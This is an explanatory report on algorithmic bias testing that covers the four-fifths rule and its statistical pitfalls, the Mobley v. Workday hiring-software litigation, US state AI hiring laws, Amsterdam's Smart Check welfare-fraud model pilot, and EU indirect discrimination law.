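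A ratio works tolerably as a reason to investigate but less well as a target. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model, remove the inputs that contribute most to a disparity, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. This may reduce unfairness, or it may only make the model harder to challenge in court. Some newer methods automate the process by searching for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim worry that the developer may then never learn why the disparity arose or what the rejected models looked like.

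The Justice Department concluded in its June 2026 opinion that the guidelines violate the Constitution, and the EEOC plans to rescind them. Rescinding them would probably matter more to employers' compliance teams than to judges, since Title VII doesn't mention the ratio. Employers would lose the assurance that federal agencies usually won't demand a validity study if the ratio is above 0.8.

In 2023 the EEOC published guidance on adverse impact in hiring software, which warned that the four-fifths rule was no substitute for a significance test. The agency cited its guidance on the subject when it supported Mobley against Workday, and later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

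### Small samples, large samples and selective jobs

If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, well below four-fifths. But choosing eight of these 20 people at random would produce a split at least this uneven 65% of the time. Selecting one more woman and one fewer man would have brought the ratio to 1.0.

Now suppose a large employer selects 50% of 50,000 men and 48% of 50,000 women. The ratio is 0.96, which looks harmless. The standard error of the gap is

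√(0.49 × 0.51 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000)) ≈ 0.0032

so the gap of 0.02 is more than six standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation. Whether it matters is another question. The gap amounts to 1,000 women who would have been selected at the men's rate, but a disparity this small could also come from a minor quirk in who applied.

The same gap in hiring rates also lowers the ratio more at a selective employer. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer's ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the gap affects only one Black applicant in 200. The second passes with 0.81, even though its gap affects about one in six. The second employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so a ratio of rejection rates would have shown a much larger disparity.

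### Pooling several employers

An audit can also get the direction of a disparity wrong. The city's rules allow an employer to rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, as long as it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. This suits vendors, who can commission one audit for many customers. But suppose two customers have these results:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
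|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 for women |
| Employer 2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 for women |
| Both together | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 0.63 for men |

Women do worse than men at both employers, but the tool appears to disadvantage men when the figures are combined. This happens because most of the women applied to the employer that accepts most applicants, and most of the men applied to the one that rejects most. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

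The remedy is to compare people who applied to the same employer, or ideally the same job, and then combine the results. Employer 1 selects 64% of all its applicants. At that rate it would have selected 256 women, but it selected 240. Employer 2 selects 19% and would have selected 19 women, but it selected 15. Together they selected 20 fewer women than expected. By the usual formula for combining such comparisons, this shortfall is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Local Law 144 doesn't require this calculation, and outsiders can't do it from the published totals.

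### Groups within groups

Pooling groups of people can hide a disparity, just as pooling employers can. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. It has selected half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the impact ratios by sex and by race are all 1.0. But when the four groups are compared separately, Black women and white men have an impact ratio of 0.67. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to show that a system can satisfy a fairness test on each characteristic while treating combinations of those characteristics very differently.

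New York's audits would catch this example because they report results for combinations of sex and race. They would miss a tool that marks down older women or disabled Black men, because they don't cover age or disability. Adding characteristics soon becomes difficult, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and most employers would have few applicants in many of them.

Small groups also produce false alarms, and comparing every group with the most-selected one makes this worse. If a tool tossed a fair coin for each applicant, with 50 people in each of the city's 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, the highest selection rate would typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%. The lowest impact ratio would be around 0.6, even though the tool treats everyone identically. Auditors can reduce the problem by reporting the uncertainty around each ratio, but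 the rules don't require it.

### How many employers comply

Few employers seem to publish the documents that the law requires. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool, others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, and outsiders can't tell which employers those are.

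Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general have ratios that high, because an employer with a low ratio has good reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that its recruiters rely on the score too little for the law to apply.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". Complaints had gone astray, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed published audits only superficially. The department had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

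The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which could make the penalties start to matter to employers, who have so far had little reason to expect large fines. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation, and each later violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer as much as $546,500.

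### What Mobley claims

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that every company rejected him. He claims the tools have a disparate impact based on race, age and disability.

The court dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it, according to the Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday is an employment agency. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent. A software vendor that is an employer's agent can be liable even though it employs none of the applicants.

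Lin relied partly on how many times employers had rejected Mobley, and how quickly. Some rejections arrived within an hour of his application and outside business hours. Their speed suggests automation, but an unbiased system can reject people quickly too. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. If each application has a 10% chance of getting through screening, 100 rejections in a row are practically impossible. If the chance is 2%, about 13% of applicants would be rejected 100 times in a row. These facts made the claim plausible, which was all Mobley needed at that stage. To win, he will need to compare applicants like him with younger, white or non-disabled ones.

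### The 2025 certification

The age claim has gone furthest. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and it lets workers in similar situations sue together if each chooses to join. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite others to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had objected that hundreds of millions of people could join, because employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Judge Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to leave the victims uninformed.

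The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. The definition excludes people whom the software rejected only because of criteria the employer had set, a case in which Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet.

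She left the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation, which is harder than it sounds. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Suppose it gave these results to 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants:

| Match | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio if this match or better is a recommendation |
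|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Good | 350 | 400 | 0.91 |
| Fair | 250 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Low | 200 | 200 | |

Older applicants are at a serious disadvantage if recruiters read only the "strong" applications, but there is no disparity if recruiters discard only the "low" ones. The right cutoff depends on how recruiters use the labels, which probably varies by employer.

Workday argued that this variation made a joint lawsuit impossible. Lin disagreed, at least for the time being. She treated the recommendation system as a single policy that applied to everyone in the collective, unlike in the Walmart case, where the claim failed because individual managers made their own decisions. A policy can have a disparate impact overall, she wrote, even if some employers show none. Her reasoning is legally sound, but as the pooling example shows, a simple national comparison of older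 and younger applicants could exaggerate, hide or reverse a disparity, depending on which jobs each group applied for.

Members of the collective don't have to show that they were qualified for the jobs. Lin reasoned that the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, which applicants can suffer even if they would have been rejected anyway. She accepted that mixing qualified and unqualified applicants might make a disparate impact harder to prove at trial, and that applicants' qualifications could affect their right to damages.

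### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age law's ban on disparate impact protects only employees, not job applicants. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had already taken that view. Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, but Lin rejected the argument, HR Dive reported. Her order, which Bussing dates to 6 March in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, also dismissed some of the claims under California law, with permission to revise them.

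In June, Lin allowed the revised claims to proceed. Workday had argued that California's employment law shouldn't apply to applicants and employers in other states. Lin held that the plaintiffs had adequately tied their claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also held that Workday can be directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. If higher courts agree, California law could apply to a large share of US hiring software, because many vendors are based in the state.

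Lin also let one plaintiff argue that a tool can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, and so screen out disabled people even if it has no data on disability. Removing disability from the inputs would not answer this claim, because it concerns proxies. Lin struck out a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff hadn't asked for permission to add it.

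### The motion to break up the collective

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to decertify the collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

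Workday mainly argues that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit. This argument has some merit. Under the plan that the Clearinghouse (2025) reproduces, an administrator checked whether each person had applied to an employer that used one of the AI features, which doesn't establish that the feature processed that person's application.

But the evidence that would settle the matter is on Workday's systems. Workday had told the court that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the employer agreed. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday hand over the applicant data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026 because Workday's contracts give it no right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that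 some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs are also partly to blame. In an order available from Justia, the court noted that their lawyers seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case. Lin had suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years as a proxy for age when looking for people to notify. An expert could also use graduation years to detect age discrimination by a hiring tool, which might itself be using them to discriminate.

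Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This suggests that a rejection alone is weak evidence about the AI's effect. It doesn't show that the AI made no difference to older applicants, because most applicants of any age get rejected. A better test would compare the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at employers with the feature on and at similar employers with it off. If the gap were clearly wider where the feature was on, the plaintiffs would have some evidence of causation.

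Workday's remaining objections concern the variety of tools and users. The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses its own settings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions. Lin could reasonably split the collective by feature instead of dissolving it, but she would still need evidence that each feature worked in much the same way for different employers.

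Other applicants have brought a claim that needs no statistics. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue under consumer-reporting law that the vendor profiled and scored applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills).

### How much a vendor's tests prove

Workday tests its tools for bias and says so in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results. According to Favro, in *AI Governance*, Beeler thought the material had "probative value", even if it was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. She still ruled that attorney-client privilege protects all of it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator.

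The plaintiffs objected that the privilege covers communications with lawyers, not facts. Beeler accepted the principle but held that a lawyer's choice of what to test, and how, can reveal legal thinking. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its tests and by giving the 2023 data on Spotlight to an outside auditor. Beeler disagreed, and Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June 2026, as Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports.

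The privilege also limits how Workday can use good results. Workday kept the privilege partly because it hadn't argued in court that testing showed its tools to be unbiased. Making that argument would risk having to disclose the data. A customer or applicant who reads that a vendor tests for bias therefore learns only that tests took place, since the vendor could say so whatever the results were.

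Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer building a model often has outcome data that nobody can recover later, so it can measure accuracy for each group as well as selection rates. Separating the tests is sensible for a defendant, but the best evidence about a tool may then be in the tests that outsiders can't see, while the published audit contains only the ratios that New York requires.

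A low ratio from a large sample, at one employer and for one kind of job, is good reason to investigate. A high one gives some reassurance about race and sex under similar conditions, but it doesn't address Mobley's age claim, because the city's audits don't cover age. A pooled audit also can't show how the tool behaves with a particular employer's applicants and settings. And an audit of Candidate Skills Match doesn't test whether skills that match the posting predict good work, which the employer would have to prove at the second step of a disparate-impact case.

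An employer that wants more than an audit summary to post on its website could ask the vendor to break the results down by job, report them at the cutoff its recruiters actually use, and include the number of people in each group. After a few months, it could also repeat the test on its own applicants and include age. These steps would not guarantee a successful defence, but the employer would at least know whether it had a problem.

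### Whether testing is a defence

State laws differ in how much credit they give for testing. Under Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, an employer can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing out that it used an automated tool. Mills calls this the strictest provision of its kind. It probably changes less than it seems to, because using an automated tool was never a recognised justification for disparate impact under Title VII.

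The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but it doesn't have to, and a test that finds no bias doesn't guarantee a ruling for the employer. The provision took effect on 1 October 2026. A year later, employers will also have to tell applicants what a tool is for, what it is called, what kinds of data it uses and how it assesses them. Connecticut's definition covers any tool whose output "meaningfully alters" an employment decision. That should make it harder for an employer to avoid the law by saying that recruiters also considered other things, as it can in New York.

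Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected basis, whatever the employer intended. The law gives no exemption for having run an audit. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, which amounts to a one-item bias blocklist. An employer could obey that rule and still violate the broader ban, since many other inputs can reveal where people live or what group they belong to.

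Colorado's original AI act of 2024 gave testing the most weight. It required developers and employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they met its requirements, including regular assessments of their systems. The state replaced that act with SB 26-189 in May 2026, but Mills still describes the Colorado law as imposing a duty of reasonable care. Under such a duty, a competent test is evidence that the employer took care, even if the tool later turns out to discriminate. The old presumption may not have survived the replacement, so employers would need to check the new text before relying on it.

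California, whose law now applies to part of Mobley's case, takes a middle position. Its October 2025 regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. They also count how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. To get credit for its tests, a vendor like Workday would have to show them to the court, and would then lose the benefit of the privilege it won in May 2026.

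## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam built Smart Check, a decision system, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city was far more open about the system than Workday, which persuaded a court to keep its bias tests confidential. When the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city provided them, and it later ran the journalists' tests on city records. Smart Check passed the city's main fairness test before it scored any live applications, but then failed on real applicants.

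### Why the city wanted a fair model

Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefit. Over six years they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) concluded that racial profiling was part of the algorithm's design.

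Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, partly because more than half of the investigations into applications that caseworkers considered suspicious found nothing wrong. In October 2020 the city government was already answering councillors' questions about how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020).

The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

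### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check scored every application for help with living costs. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. One curve might show how risk changes with an applicant's assets, for example. The model adds up the curves' values, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An official can therefore see how much each input contributed to a score.

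The model had 15 inputs, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. This blocklist was much stricter than Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. But Amsterdam's permitted inputs could still act as proxies, for example if recent migrants have a different number of addresses on file from lifelong residents.

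Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The model could not reject anyone by itself, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime.

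### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city's metric was the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model flags even though their applications do not warrant investigation. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so they should affect the same percentage of each group.

The published methodology, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for the original model on several metrics:

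| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged applicants (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of those it flagged had done nothing wrong. The city rejected that measure, arguing that it mostly describes how efficient the predictions are. As in the COMPAS dispute, the metrics conflicted because base rates differed between groups.

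Unlike the false positive rate, the false positive share doesn't require outcomes for people the model didn't flag. Its weakness is that it depends on the base rate:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications warranted investigation. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, the false positive rates would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants with nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would have been about 30% more likely to be investigated.

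### The first model and the caseworkers

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Measured by false positive share, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model produced these gaps even though it did not receive nationality or gender as inputs.

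The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern of errors.

Caseworkers' bias against Dutch applicants may have led to the model's bias against non-Dutch applicants. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 50 in each group have made serious errors. Caseworkers are more suspicious of the Dutch applicants, so they investigate 100 of them and only 75 of the others, and find 45 serious errors in each group. Serious errors would then appear in 45% of the investigated Dutch cases and 60% of the investigated non-Dutch cases, although the true rate is 5% in both groups. A model trained on these cases would learn to treat traits common among non-Dutch applicants as warning signs.

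Neither the city nor the journalists established that this happened. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, described a more familiar danger. If caseworkers make more mistakes about one ethnic group and those mistakes stay in the records, the model learns to associate that group with more cheating. The city conceded that deciding which past cases counted as "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

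### How reweighting worked

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they reduced the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. A common version chooses the weights so that the outcome is equally frequent in every group. This invented example has 1,000 past cases, of which 510, or 51%, warranted investigation:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if the rate were 51% in both groups | Weight |
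|---|---|---|---|
| Western, warranted investigation | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, did not | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, warranted investigation | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, did not | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Each weight is the third column divided by the second. After weighting, a trait that is merely more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps the model predict the outcome. The developer needs to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions as these.

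On the earlier applications, reweighting removed most of the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. The city did not try to correct any other disparity, and the disparity affecting men remained.

The groups' false discovery rates moved further apart, and so did the false positive rates of full-time parents and people without children. Parents had already been worse off under the first model. A correction can widen other gaps because it changes how much the model relies on inputs that also carry information about other groups. For example, if the retrained model relies less on addresses and more on household income, it may treat migrants better and parents worse.

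The city's bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, a spokesperson later confirmed, so it missed the effect on parents. Lighthouse Reports found the effect by testing eight groupings, which covered sex, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran these tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

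### The live pilot

By spring 2023 the model seemed ready. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in its register entry that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists both advantages.

During the pilot the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the register gives April to July. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The disparities changed direction:

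| | First model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, earlier applications | Reweighted model, live pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality: more wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex: more wrongly flagged | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% | Women |

The model also failed at its main task, because it increased the number of investigations and those investigations were about as likely to find a problem as they had been under the caseworkers. The city could no longer compare the model and the caseworkers on the same applicants because, according to the methodology, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, although the joint investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

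Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications warrant investigation, and that such cases otherwise look the same in both. A score of 0.56 then means:

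odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

So the model would flag people with a 9% chance of needing an investigation as if the chance were 56%. To flag only people whose true chance was at least 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true figure may differ. But the problem would remain unless live applicants had serious errors about as often as people already under suspicion.

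Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily corrected the new disparities, which are harder to explain. The earlier test had used applications made at least a year before the pilot. If the differences between groups had shrunk or changed by the summer of 2023, a correction fitted to the old gap would overshoot. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences. The published results are not enough to distinguish these explanations from each other or from chance.

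### What 1,600 applications can show

Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. It would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, the same gap as in the pilot. With numbers this small, the 95% margin of error runs from 7% less often to 62% more often, so the gap could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 196 women and 160 men, the gap would still be 22%, but the range would be 2% to 47% more often, and chance would be a less likely explanation.

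If the shares wrongly flagged were about 10% and 12%, as in the first case, the city would need around 3,200 applications from each sex, four times the size of the pilot, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have supplied roughly enough applications, but it would also have meant another year of needless investigations.

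The shortage is worse for combinations of groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for bias against migrants in general could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain areas. If the pilot had included 200 migrant women and wrongly flagged 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of wrongful flags would be about 6% to 14%, which would be consistent with treatment much better or much worse than average.

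Auditors have more data to work with once a system has run for years. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment system using five years of real decisions, and notes that such evidence about deployed public-sector AI remains limited. But if a city waits that long to test its model, the errors may harm more people in the meantime.

### Whether the tests worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. De Koning said the city could not say "definitely" that the model wasn't discriminating. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in the autumn of 2024. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

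The safeguards partly worked, because the city measured the harm in the live pilot and stopped before it spread. But the test on earlier applications had encouraged the city to continue. The city could have run the reweighted model on current applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the first version. That would have revealed the excess of flags before anyone was investigated because of them.

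Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping the trial was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

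A case from October 2026 supports the point that welfare agencies need to test their existing decisions too. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reported that the fraud unit of the UWV, the national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The finding came from an internal analysis that the UWV's board had held since the previous December. The social affairs minister has called for a thorough investigation.

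Still, the caseworkers' bias is a weak argument for Smart Check, because the pilot model had the same pattern of errors and was no more reliable than they were at finding problems. The better conclusion is that the city should also have tried to correct the caseworkers' decisions.

### Objections to scoring applicants at all

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The members' criticisms led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but the members wanted the project to end. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". The city went ahead anyway. A 2024 article described in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council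 with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". This is accurate but omits the council's main advice, which was to stop the experiment.

The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, and that caseworkers already reviewed every application. No fairness metric addresses the council's objection. If the model had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, it would have passed the city's test and still scored every applicant, which the council considered illegitimate.

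De Zwart similarly doubts whether a government may judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, and he considers that behaviour fundamentally unpredictable. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would by contrast allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions if the system avoids protected characteristics. Smart Check already avoided them, and doing so made little difference to the outcome.

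A right of appeal may not satisfy benefit recipients either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that offering a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) extends the objection to risk profiling in general, which it defines as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. It argues that such systems select people for investigation mainly because they resemble a group, not because they did anything that concretely indicates fraud, and that governments have published very little evidence that the systems work. Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, migration and crime control, even where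 humans make the final decisions.

The argument about resemblance is strong against Smart Check, whose inputs included whether someone had received benefits before. It is a weaker defence of the old process, because a caseworker's suspicion can also rest on resemblance. An office that fully accepted the argument would investigate only concrete discrepancies, such as undeclared income on a bank statement, or check people at random. Random checks treat everyone alike, but if 3% of applications were fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 checks would find no fraud.

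Courts can also stop a system without choosing a fairness metric. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects private life.

De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Anyone it flagged by mistake would then receive an unnecessary offer of help. Since 2022, the agency that pays childcare benefits has used an algorithm with a comparable aim. It identifies parents who may have to repay large sums, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of them found through the algorithm.

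In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported serious flaws in that system, including the risk that the agency would use parents' disclosures for fraud control. Colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

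## What European Union law asks of bias testing

Amsterdam chose its own fairness metric because no law specified one. The European Union laws that apply to a system like Smart Check also set no minimum score for fairness tests. Equality laws prohibit discrimination by employers, landlords and public bodies. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a duty to look for bias in the data behind some decision systems.

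### How courts decide indirect discrimination

In the United States, disparate treatment is intentional. In EU law, even direct discrimination requires no intent, as Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out. An organisation therefore can't escape liability for direct or indirect discrimination by proving that it meant no harm. A claim of indirect discrimination goes roughly like this:

1. The claimant identifies a neutral rule and a comparison group, such as everyone who applied for the same job.
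2. The claimant shows that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Statistics can help with this, but the law doesn't always require them.
3. If the facts suggest discrimination, the organisation has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary.

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case before the European Court of Justice, two British women challenged a rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, when the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify. Women were 0.89 times as likely as men to qualify, which would pass the US four-fifths rule, but 1.38 times as likely to be excluded. The Court recommended comparing the proportions of men and women who can meet a rule as well as the proportions who can't.

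The court did not say how large a gap has to be. It said the 1985 figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could also count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and was large enough. The women still lost, because the judges accepted the government's justification for the rule.

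*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a neutral rule that applied by neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up on pylons in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at an accessible height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could bring a complaint, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her neighbours.

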